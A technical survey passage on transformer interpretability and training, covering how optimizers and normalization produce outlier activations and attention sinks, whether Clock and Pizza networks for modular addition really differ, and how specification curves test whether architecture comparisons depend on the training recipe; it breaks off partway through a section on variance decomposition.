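Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of very large activations in a language model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached absolute values above 6, their threshold for an outlier. To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, the average of ((x − mean)/standard deviation)⁴ over the coordinates of one token.

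The coordinates of a vector pointing in a random direction behave like draws from a normal distribution, and so do the coordinates of a sum of such vectors. A stream without a privileged basis should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a normal distribution. A vector with a single non-zero coordinate out of 1,280 would have a kurtosis of about 1,280. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, and a random rotation reduced it to almost exactly 3.

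They first replaced LayerNorm with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and has one gain for all coordinates. The model performed equally well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Elhage and colleagues next considered rounding. Computers lose small digits when they add small numbers to large ones, so a network might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. To test this, they rotated the trained model's weights, which spreads those features across coordinates. The loss stayed close to 3.02, and the change was much smaller than the differences between seeds.

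Rounding could still have mattered during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. One model used the same rotation wherever a layer read from or wrote to the residual stream. The stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the coordinates used inside the layers. The other model used a different rotation at every read and write, and only small traces of outliers remained. Both models trained as well as the original, so transformers don't need outliers to work well.

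The outliers had followed the coordinates in which the weights are stored, and Adam depends on those coordinates. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 10 and 0.1. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so it moves both weights by about the same amount. If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradients become about 7.0 and 7.1. Adam again moves both coordinates equally, but this now changes only the first of the original weights. SGD makes the same move in either set of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam for this reason, but they did not train a model with another optimizer and said they had not proved that Adam was the cause.

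### Replacing or rotating Adam

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran that test on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. They also introduced OrthoAdam, an optimizer that leaves the architecture unchanged. It rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back.

Kurtosis was 140 for Adam, 5.0 for SGD with momentum, 3.2 for plain SGD and 3.0 for OrthoAdam. The SGD models trained eight times as long. SGD with momentum reached a lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) than Adam, 25.3 against 26.6, so poor training does not explain its low kurtosis.

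This is strong evidence that Adam can cause outliers. But all of these models used a single normalization gain and a modified softmax, softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator so that a head can attend to nothing. The SGD runs therefore don't show that SGD would prevent outliers in a standard transformer. Kaul and colleagues did vary the normalization under both Adam and OrthoAdam, again with softmax-1:

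| Normalization | Kurtosis, Adam | Kurtosis, OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 245 | 188 |
| RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | 230 | 381 |
| RMSNorm, one gain in total | 140 | 3 |

RMSNorm rescales the vector without subtracting the mean. Changing only the normalization leaves a kurtosis of at least 140, changing only the optimizer leaves at least 188, and changing both removes the outliers. This pattern follows from the rotation argument, because either an optimizer or a normalization layer that treats coordinates individually is enough to make some coordinates behave differently from the rest.

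Elhage and colleagues' first experiment replaced LayerNorm but still trained with Adam. If either LayerNorm or Adam is enough to produce the outliers, as the table suggests, then replacing only LayerNorm would leave them in place. The experiment therefore could not rule out LayerNorm as a cause in general.

Kaul and colleagues also crossed the two kinds of softmax with the two optimizers, using a single normalization gain and a longer run:

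| | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, later tokens | Attention mostly on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, softmax | 515 | 142 | 53% |
| Adam, softmax-1 | 175 | 144 | 2% |
| OrthoAdam, softmax | 446 | 20 | 42% |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 10 | 7 | 2% |

The last column is the share of cases in which a head, at a given position, attends most to the first token. This share depends almost entirely on the softmax. The outliers at later tokens depend mainly on the optimizer, but those at the first token nearly disappear only when both the softmax and the optimizer change.

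Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention sinks and outlier activations are unrelated. Their GPT-2 results fit that conclusion for later tokens but not for the first token. The results for their small Llama model don't fit it either, because the kurtosis of later tokens was 170 with OrthoAdam alone but 7 when softmax-1 was added.

### Pre-norm layers and diagonal optimizers

Adam is a diagonal optimizer, meaning that it rescales each weight's gradient separately. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between such optimizers and pre-norm layers, the usual design in which a normalization layer comes before each component. Their alternative, the Outlier Protected block, has no standard normalization layers, scales down what each component adds to the residual stream, and normalizes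 only the queries and keys.

They trained three kinds of transformer with 125 million parameters under several optimizer settings. The three settings below use the same learning rate. SOAP runs AdamW in rotated coordinates that it learns from the gradients during training.

| Kurtosis | AdamW | AdamW, larger ε | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 61.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 |
| Pre-norm with gated attention | 28.8 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
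| Outlier Protected | 12.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

This kurtosis averages over inputs first and has a minimum of 1, so the figures are not comparable with Kaul and colleagues'. Switching from AdamW to SOAP lowers it by 56 (12-fold) in the pre-norm network and by 11 (10-fold) in the Outlier Protected one. The interaction between architecture and optimizer is therefore large in absolute terms but almost disappears on a log scale.

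The middle row is better evidence because the ranking of the two architectures reverses when the optimizer changes. Gated attention, which lets a head switch off its own output, halves the kurtosis of the ordinary pre-norm network under AdamW. Under SOAP, however, the gated network has three times the kurtosis of the ordinary one. The kurtosis figures don't include the spread between training seeds, so the reversal needs to be replicated.

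He and colleagues also derived an identity that helps to explain how architecture and optimizer could act together. Take *n* inputs and *d* coordinates, and scale the activations so that their mean square is 1. Then

n²d × kurtosis + Σ (overlaps between different coordinates)² = Σ (overlaps between inputs)²

where the overlap of two coordinates is the sum of their products over all inputs, and the overlap of two inputs is the sum of their products over all coordinates. The last sum includes each input's overlap with itself. If a network gives different inputs similar representations, the right side grows, and the left side has to grow with it, through either larger outliers or more correlated coordinates. In a pre-norm model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the worst outliers was also the one with the most similar representations, with an average similarity above 0.8.

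The identity doesn't determine which term on the left grows. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that the optimizer does. In its analysis, Adam produces outliers because it doesn't easily build up correlations between coordinates, while SOAP spreads the same quantity over those correlations. The paper proves that the main contribution to kurtosis growth is no larger under SOAP than under a diagonal optimizer. On this account, the optimizer affects how a total that depends on the architecture is divided between outliers and correlations.

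SOAP removed most of the outliers from one network with LayerNorm, but OrthoAdam barely reduced them in another. This may be because SOAP learns its rotation while OrthoAdam draws it at random, but the two studies also used different networks and measures. Training one network with both optimizers would help to settle the disagreement.

With AdamW, lower learning rates reduced outliers, and so did a larger ε, which weakens Adam's rescaling of small gradients. In pre-norm models with 7 billion parameters, average kurtosis rose above 600. The Outlier Protected block kept it below 10 with a similar loss, even though the settings had been tuned for the pre-norm model. Raising ε in the pre-norm model also kept kurtosis below 10, but made training much slower. Even at this size, changing either the architecture or the optimizer settings was enough to prevent extreme outliers.

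### Larger models trained with Muon

Muon is the non-diagonal optimizer with the most use in large models. It writes the averaged gradient of a weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds their strengths, and then discards the strengths:

UΣVᵀ → UVᵀ

If the gradient is rotated to RUΣVᵀ, the step becomes RUVᵀ, which is the old step with the same rotation. Muon therefore has no preferred coordinates. But most users still train the embeddings and normalization gains with Adam.

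Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They used the Muon optimizer, changed the network to use a single normalization gain, and added a learned matrix, next to the embeddings, that can spread large values over many coordinates. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so a normal distribution has an excess kurtosis of 0.

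| Optimizer | Changes to the network | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | none | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | none | 1,575 |
| Muon, also for embeddings | none | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | extra matrix | 703 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | single gain | 67 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | both | 0.04 |

Muon in its usual form lowered excess kurtosis by only 13%. This agrees with *S2D* (2026), which reports large outliers with both AdamW and Muon. The outliers disappeared only after Park and colleagues dealt with both remaining sources of coordinate dependence, the gains and the Adam-trained embeddings.

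Park and colleagues conclude that outliers are "consequences of training strategies". Their experiment doesn't establish this, because two of their three changes were to the network and they never tested those two together with Adam. Those two changes might have been enough without Muon. Kaul and colleagues measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and a single gain, which suggests that Muon was needed, but their network was a tenth of the size and lacked the extra matrix. That matrix is also hard to classify as part of the architecture or part of the training, because it can be merged into the embeddings after training and so changes how the network learns without changing what it can compute.

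Park and colleagues then trained a model with all three changes on a trillion tokens, and its kurtosis stayed low throughout. The model had no massive activations but still had attention sinks. This is the clearest evidence that outliers are avoidable in a model of useful size and that sinks don't require them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon. The variant also caps attention scores by rescaling the query and key weights, which is a second difference from AdamW. Without a matching model trained with AdamW, measuring Kimi K2's outliers would not show how much Muon contributes to them.

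### Changing one setting at a time in 7-billion-parameter models

Sun and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then changed one setting at a time. The sink ratio is the share of attention heads that give a sink token attention above a fixed threshold.

| Change from the baseline | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
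| *Training* | | | |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 18.6% | 1,447 | 11.8 |
| Twice the learning rate | 51.5% | 3,773 | 10.0 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Twice the tokens | 63.3% | 1,848 | 9.5 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| *Architecture* | | | |
| GELU feed-forward blocks instead of SwiGLU | 69.3% | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
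| Bounded function instead of normalization | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Attention heads of size 8 instead of 128 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |

Sinks and massive activations can each be reduced without reducing the other. An extra normalization layer removes most of the massive activations and leaves the sinks almost unchanged. Training only on later positions makes sinks rare but increases the largest activation tenfold.

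Changing only the learning rate and training length moves the sink ratio from 18.6% to 63.3%, a range of 45 points. The 23-point gap between the two types of feed-forward block is smaller, and Sun and colleagues measured it at a single learning rate, so it may partly reflect how well that rate suits each type. The architectural effects on massive activations are more convincing, because the last four architectural changes all bring the largest activation down to 520 or less, while no training change in the table brings it below 1,447.

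Sun and colleagues' results only loosely support their view that the sink ratio is a good indicator of how well training is going. Keeping the learning rate constant raised the sink ratio to 56.8% but worsened perplexity to 10.7. The gated network has hardly any sinks, yet its perplexity is as good as the baseline's. A low learning rate may also delay sinks rather than prevent them, since the baseline gained more of them with further training.

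The experiment doesn't show what happens when two settings change together. Removing weight decay adds 8,457 to the largest activation, which multiplies it by 3.2. In a network with extra normalization, the largest activation is 520 with weight decay. Removing weight decay there would raise it to about 9,000 if the effect adds the same amount, or about 1,700 if it multiplies by the same factor. The value might hardly change if the extra layer limits what each block can add. Only training a network with extra normalization and no weight decay would show which of these happens, which matters to engineers who rely on extra normalization to avoid large activations.

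Sun and colleagues describe the joint occurrence of attention sinks and massive activations as "largely an architectural artifact" and identify pre-norm as the key choice. Every model in their experiments used AdamW. Their evidence supports the claim for transformers trained with that optimizer, but He and colleagues' results with SOAP suggest that pre-norm has a much smaller effect under some other optimizers.

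### How massive activations grow and shrink

With pre-norm, large activations are almost harmless in the forward pass because normalization rescales them. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) argue that these activations have their effect during training. A token that receives attention from many later positions also receives gradients from all of them. In the models they examined, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. The larger an activation is, the smaller the gradient that passes back through RMSNorm, so a massive activation reduces this excess gradient.

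Chen and colleagues tested this with a modification that weakens the gradients collected at the sink. Massive activations became much smaller, but the sinks remained. The same happened in a control that changed the gradients but not the forward computation. Massive activations therefore depend on how gradients flow during training, and two networks with the same forward computation can differ in how large these activations become.

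McClendon and colleagues studied what limits this growth, mainly in a model with 51 million parameters trained with AdamW. They continued training from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without weight decay. The median activation kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under a declining schedule. Weight decay therefore causes the downturn, and the schedule strengthens it. This result concerns the general scale of activations, since the largest single activation levelled off at a constant learning rate instead of falling.

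They also varied λ. Stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier and lower, with a height roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so four times the decay halves the peak. A simple balance gives this relation. If the optimizer's push on an activation of size *m* weakens as c/m, and decay pulls it back by λm, growth stops when

c/m = λm, so m = √(c/λ)

McClendon and colleagues chose the form c/m to fit the measured peaks, so the peaks are not an independent test of it. But a push of c/m also implies that the weights behind the activation grow with the square root of time before the peak, which McClendon and colleagues observed. The balance does not explain the activation's later decline. At λ = 0.1, those weights kept growing while the activation shrank, and the reason is unknown.

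These findings fit Sun and colleagues' much larger models, where removing weight decay tripled the largest activation and doubling the training tokens halved it.

AdamW seems to maintain massive activations as well as help create them. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, McClendon and colleagues estimated how strongly the gradient supports the weights that produce the large coordinates, compared with how strongly weight decay pulls those weights toward zero. The raw gradient's support was about a hundredth as strong as weight decay's pull, but after AdamW rescaled the gradient, its support was stronger than that pull.

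The random seed determines which coordinates become large. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest was coordinate 207 with one seed and 263 with another. Three Pythia models that differed only in seed had no coordinate in common among their three largest. In the Pythia model tracked through training, the three largest were settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. The choice must be random because Adam treats coordinates separately but applies the same rule to each, so renumbering them changes nothing. The number of large coordinates, the layer where they first appear and the position of the sink also varied between seeds.

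### Which cause explains which part

Attention sinks come mainly from the architecture, particularly softmax attention without a gate. They appeared under Adam, OrthoAdam and Muon, and changes to attention removed them. The training recipe affects how common they are, and which positions count towards the loss can matter as much as the architecture.

Large values concentrate in single coordinates only if something treats coordinates individually. Adam is one such cause and per-coordinate gains are probably another, so removing either may have little effect while the other remains. The values' extreme size is a joint effect. Pre-norm lets them grow with little penalty, Adam's rescaling sustains them, and weight decay limits them. Only the choice of which coordinate holds them is purely due to chance.

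A claim that one transformer design produces massive activations and another doesn't should therefore specify the optimizer and the weight decay. The most informative run missing from Park and colleagues' experiment is their modified network trained with Adam, which would be a small addition. If its kurtosis also stayed near zero, the changes to the network would be enough to keep it there without Muon.

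## Checking that the measured mechanisms differ

Massive activations are easy to recognize by checking whether a number exceeds a threshold. Most learned mechanisms are harder to identify, and an apparent difference between architectures can come from the way researchers measured them. Researchers should therefore establish that the mechanisms differ before asking what caused the difference. For modular addition, one group concluded in 2023 that two versions of a transformer learn different algorithms. In 2025 another group re-examined two of the same trained networks and concluded that the algorithm is the same.

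### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. One version had ordinary learnable attention. The other had uniform attention, which gives every position the same weight regardless of the input, so the network amounts to an MLP that receives the sum of its two inputs.

In the networks they analysed, both versions placed the numbers on circles. With w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k, the number *a* becomes the point

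E_a = (cos wa, sin wa)

According to Zhong and colleagues, the two versions then combine the points differently:

Clock: (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b))

Pizza: (E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

Zhong and colleagues gave the name "Clock" to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, and thought that attention made its multiplication of sines and cosines possible. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle, which requires only addition. All midpoints with the same answer lie on one line through the circle's centre. To find the answer, the MLP has to double the angle w(a+b)/2, which it can do with absolute values because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

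The two algorithms give a candidate answer *c* different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza's confidence depend on how far apart *a* and *b* are. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees, three sums that all give 2 get these scores for the right answer:

| Sum | a − b | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
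| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a uniform-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

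### Two metrics and a sharp transition

Zhong and colleagues defined two metrics to measure these differences. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the two inputs' embeddings. It should be 100% for a Pizza, which uses only the sum of the embeddings. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It should be near 0 for a Pizza and higher for a Clock.

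| | Uniform attention | Learnable attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The researchers then trained networks with a mixture of the two kinds of attention. As the share of learnable attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza scores to Clock scores. Wider networks needed a larger share before they switched. At a width of 1,024, the researchers found, after several tries, a network with fully learnable attention that still scored as a Pizza. They concluded that which algorithm a network learns depends on how strong attention is relative to the linear layers.

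Zhong and colleagues trained all these transformers with one recipe, AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 2, so their result is a fixed-recipe contrast. Their main analysis also covers only networks with almost perfectly circular embeddings, 34% of the one-layer transformers, so they selected networks by a result of training.

### A shared algorithm at a more abstract level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that MLPs and both kinds of transformer follow one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. If the first two are 3 and 10, for example, the third must be 10. In the networks, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer to a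 set of candidates, and the sets for several frequencies overlap at the correct answer. The paper's probabilistic argument suggests that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

The account rests on what the researchers call a simple neuron, one whose value before the activation function is

cos(wa + φ_a) + cos(wb + φ_b)

where the phases φ_a and φ_b are constants that training sets. To test this, they replaced the neurons' values with fitted curves and checked whether the network still got every answer right. They did this for networks with one to four layers, using ten seeds at each combination of learning rate and weight decay. The first layer passed across a wide range of settings in every architecture. In later layers, MLPs could still manage with curves of this form, but transformers needed extra terms that depend directly on a + b.

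Architecture therefore still matters within the shared account, and it also affects how many frequencies a network learns. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus, while those with a trainable embedding learned only a handful.

### A disc in both kinds of attention

In December 2025, the same group challenged the 2023 claim more directly. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) recorded each first-layer neuron's value for all 3,481 input pairs and grouped the neurons by their main frequency. They then analysed each group as a whole using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

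Their analysis included two transformers that Zhong and colleagues had released, one labelled Clock and one Pizza. In both, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc. An MLP that adds its two embeddings gave the same result. A Pizza's vector sums form a disc, whereas a Clock's angle sums would have formed a ring. In an MLP that concatenates its embeddings, four directions each accounted for about 25% of the variation, and the points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

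A theorem in the paper explains the two shapes. If a simple neuron has the same phase φ for both inputs, then

cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

Every such neuron is a mixture of the two coordinates of E_a + E_b, so the group forms a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons depend on cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb separately, so the group forms a torus.

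The theorem assumes that all the neurons are simple, that the phases for *a* and *b* follow the same distribution, and that they vary enough for the neurons not to be copies of one another. In practice, a neuron's two phases are only approximately equal. If they differ by an angle Δ, a share sin²(Δ/2) of the neuron's variation lies outside the disc, so a 99% fit corresponds to a typical difference of about 11 degrees or less.

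The researchers trained hundreds of one-layer networks and checked the phases by finding the input pair that activated each neuron most. A neuron with equal phases responds most strongly when a = b. Most neurons peaked near that line in both transformers and the MLP that adds, but the peaks were spread widely in the MLP that concatenates. The researchers compared these distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.034 between the two transformers, which use different kinds of attention, about 0.1 between either transformer and the MLP that adds, and at least 0.17 between the MLP that concatenates and any other network.

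They also used a topological method that counts holes, which distinguishes a disc from a ring or a torus. They ran 100 seeds per architecture at each depth from one to three layers. The first layer mostly gave discs in both transformers and in the MLP that adds, and a torus in the MLP that concatenates.

The phase measurements cannot test whether the neurons are simple, because the researchers assumed they were in order to read off the phases. A neuron that computed the Clock's angle sum would violate the theorem's first assumption, so the theorem alone cannot rule out Clocks. The evidence against Clocks comes from the fitted curves and the shapes.

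### Whether the algorithms are the same

The disc is good evidence against one part of the 2023 claim, that learnable attention delivers the sum of the angles to the MLP, but it does not rule out every difference between the two versions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few first-layer neurons in networks with learnable attention also respond directly to a + b, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. This is a small amount of the multiplication that the Clock requires.

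The older metrics also separate the two versions, with a discrepancy of 0.775 for gradient symmetricity and 0.208 for distance irrelevance, although individual networks overlap. The paper nevertheless describes the two versions as very close under all metrics. It also calls both "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with the disc.

Another difficulty is that a disc should make the output depend on a − b, but the output of Zhong and colleagues' learnable-attention network hardly depends on it. Some later step must compensate, perhaps through the neurons that respond to a + b.

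Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found a compensation of this kind in transformers with uniform attention, the supposed Pizzas. In the network they studied most closely, the full output fitted the Clock's formula better than the Pizza's, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the part of the output from the absolute value fitted the Pizza's formula better, with 0.99 against 0.85. Most neurons also carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. That wave raises the right answer's score where the Pizza's factor is close to zero, which makes the total look like a Clock. Across 151 seeds, about 84% of neurons had twice their main frequency as their second-strongest frequency.

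Zhong and colleagues had found that the Pizza's formula fit a uniform-attention network better than the Clock's, by 99% to 75%. But they had first reduced the embeddings to a single circle, which removes the doubled frequencies. The same kind of network can therefore look like a Pizza or a Clock depending on which part researchers measure.

Some of the disagreement is about the level of description. McCracken and colleagues refer to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and its physical implementation. They place their shared account at the level of the problem, even though they call it an algorithm, and accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could implement it. Their account is therefore compatible with the claim that attention changes how a network combines its inputs. The disc is a more serious challenge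 to that claim because it concerns the same vector as the Clock and Pizza formulas.

*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a 2025 conference abstract by the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues), describes both transformers as having Pizza-type neurons in the first layer and Clock-type interactions in later layers and in the output. This description is more precise and fits the evidence better than saying that the two use different algorithms, or that they are identical. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) still presents Clock and Pizza as two algorithms for the same task, but also cites the unified account and doesn't choose between the two views.

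Large language models raise the same problem. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a group of 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for ordinary addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. As a group, these neurons form one addition circuit, but the circuit divides into several parallel computations that must be combined to identify the answer because each is ambiguous alone.

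One effect of architecture remains. Zhong and colleagues also found that an MLP that concatenates its inputs behaves very differently from one that adds them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group the disc and the torus together because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. This is a loose definition of sameness, since the projection discards information. All pairs of opposite numbers on a circle have the same vector sum, but the pairs remain distinct on the torus. The definition still excludes the Clock's ring, which requires products and so cannot be a linear projection of the torus.

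Unlike the reversals caused by learning rate or weight decay, this one required no new training, because only the measurement changed and the released networks kept the same weights. But that direct comparison covers just one network of each kind. The statistics on phases come from new networks trained with Adam and much weaker regularization than Zhong and colleagues used. In these new networks, the penalty was 25 times stronger for learnable attention than for uniform attention. The statistics are good evidence that the disc is common, but they don't show how often it occurs under the original training settings.

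### A procedure for comparing mechanisms

The researcher should choose the level at which to describe the mechanisms before looking at the results, preferably by writing a formula for a particular place in the network. For example, a measurement can refute the claim that the input to the MLP forms a ring in one architecture and a disc in the other. The researcher should also specify which transformations the comparison will ignore, such as only rotations or any linear change of coordinates. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), whether two representations count as equivalent depends on this choice.

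Researchers need more than one measure, and the measures should rest on different assumptions. For instance, measuring how concentrated a network's embeddings are in a few frequencies cannot distinguish a Clock from a Pizza, because both use circles. At least one test should intervene in the network, as McCracken and colleagues did when they replaced neurons with fitted curves. If two measures disagree, researchers should find out which part of the network each one responds to, which is how Yip and colleagues discovered the role of the doubled frequencies.

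A difference between architectures also needs to be compared with the difference between seeds of one architecture. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested their discrepancies by sampling thousands of points from neurons pooled across networks. With so many points, even a discrepancy of 0.034 was statistically significant, but two sets of seeds from the same architecture might differ by as much. It is better to calculate the distance between every pair of networks, then compare pairs from different architectures with pairs from the same one. The researcher can test whether the difference is significant by shuffling the architecture labels of whole networks. Three networks per architecture are too few, because six networks can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 10%. With five per architecture there are 126 ways, and it can fall to 0.8%.

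Finally, the researcher should try each measure on networks whose mechanism is known, including some built by hand. For the Clock and Pizza metrics, a calculation is enough to reveal problems. An exact Clock gives every right answer the same score, so its distance irrelevance is zero divided by zero. The trained network's value of 0.85 therefore describes variation that the Clock formula doesn't explain. An exact Clock's gradient symmetricity is cos(w(a−b)) for each pair, which averages to zero, so the trained network's 33% was already a sign that it was not a pure Clock.

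The MLP with concatenated inputs has no attention, yet it scores towards the Clock end on both metrics, so such a score cannot show that attention did the multiplying. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used their two MLPs as references for the disc and the torus, but they had no reference network that was known to add angles. Testing their method on one would show whether it can detect a Clock, and testing it on blends of that network and a Pizza in known proportions would show how small a Clock contribution it can detect.

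## Sensitivity of a conclusion to the training recipe

A carefully measured difference between two architectures may still hold only under the recipe the researcher used. Other people will train with other learning rates, weight decays and optimizers, so they need to know what range of recipes preserves the difference and which recipes remove or reverse it. Psychologists have developed tools for a similar problem, in which reasonable people can analyse the same data in different ways and reach opposite conclusions.

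### Specification curves and multiverse analysis

Steegen and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis in 2016. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) describes how they took a disputed study of how women's menstrual cycle and relationship status affect their political preferences, listed reasonable alternatives to each decision in the analysis, and repeated the analysis for every combination. The claimed effect depended heavily on these decisions, especially on who counted as single.

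*Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) describes a closely related method. The researcher lists analyses that are all justified and don't duplicate one another, plots their results together to show which choices matter, and then tests the results jointly.

In a comparison of architectures, each point on the curve is one recipe. For each setting, the experimenter lists the values that a competent person might defend, then trains both architectures under every combination of values, or a random sample of combinations, and calculates the gap between the architectures for each recipe. Plotting the gaps from smallest to largest, with the settings marked underneath, shows how many recipes favour each architecture and what those recipes have in common. To test the whole curve, the experimenter can shuffle the architecture labels of the runs within each recipe many times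 and count how often a shuffled curve favours one architecture at least as strongly as the real curve does.

Reanalysing a survey takes very little work and uses the same data each time, but every new recipe needs new training runs. Each point on the curve has its own noise from the seeds, so a gap slightly below zero is not enough to show a reversal. The method works for learned representations as well as scores, and *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations* (2024) applies it to them.

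### Fifteen comparisons from two sweeps

In Manir and Rupa's sweeps over λ, all three seeds grokked at three MLP settings and five transformer settings, which gives 15 possible pairings. The table shows the transformer's mean delay divided by the MLP's, so the transformer is faster wherever the number is below 1.

| Transformer's λ | MLP, λ = 0.0001 | MLP, λ = 0.0005 | MLP, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
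| 0.1 | 0.92 | 4.47 | 8.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.44 | 2.58 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

The ratios range from 0.11 to 8.00, with a median of 0.95. The transformer is faster in 9 pairings and slower in 6. Someone who chose a single pairing could report that transformers grok nine times faster than MLPs, or eight times slower.

The 15 pairings should not count equally. Five of the transformer's nine wins come from the MLP with λ = 0.0001, which takes almost nine times as long to grok as the same network with λ = 0.001. Few people who had tried several values would keep that setting, or the transformer's λ = 0.1. Without those two settings, eight pairings remain, the ratios range from 0.53 to 2.58, and each architecture wins four.

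The count also depends on how the experimenter spaced the grid. The 1/λ rule predicts delays of about 115,000 and 77,000 steps for the MLP at λ = 0.0002 and 0.0003. If Manir and Rupa had included those two settings and the predictions held, the transformer would have won 17 pairings and lost 8, with no change to the networks.

Weighting the pairings by plausibility removes this dependence on the grid, but the result then depends on the weights. Suppose a reader expects 80% of experimenters to train the MLP with λ = 0.001 and 20% with 0.0005, and considers the transformer's four higher settings equally likely. The transformer is then faster in 35% of cases. Swapping the two MLP percentages raises this to 65%. The experimenter should therefore choose the weights before seeing the results and base them on how people really train, for example on the settings in published papers.

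Noise also affects the count. Manir and Rupa repeated two settings of each architecture with five seeds, and using the five-seed averages where they exist reduces the transformer's wins from 9 of 15 to 6. The 15 ratios also provide less evidence than 15 independent results would, because they come from only eight averages. One unlucky average affects a whole row or column, so a test that assumes independence would be invalid.

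The table leaves out the settings at which some or all seeds failed to grok. Pairing each of the seven MLP settings with each of the six transformer settings gives 42 comparisons. If a setting with any failures counts as losing to a setting with none, the transformer wins 29, the MLP wins 9, and 4 are undecided. The transformer tolerated a fiftyfold range of λ, compared with tenfold for the MLP. But the sweep included two values too strong for the MLP to fit its training data and none that strong for the transformer.

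A specification curve also cannot remove a confounder that all its specifications share, which here is the difference in optimizer.

### Which settings the gap depends on

Variance decomposition measures how much each setting contributes to the variation along the curve. Write D for the gap between architectures under a recipe with two settings, x₁ and x₂, that vary independently. Functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, splits D into an overall average, a part that depends only on x₁, a part that depends only on x₂, and an interaction. The variances of these parts add up:

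Var(D) = V₁ + V₂ + V₁₂

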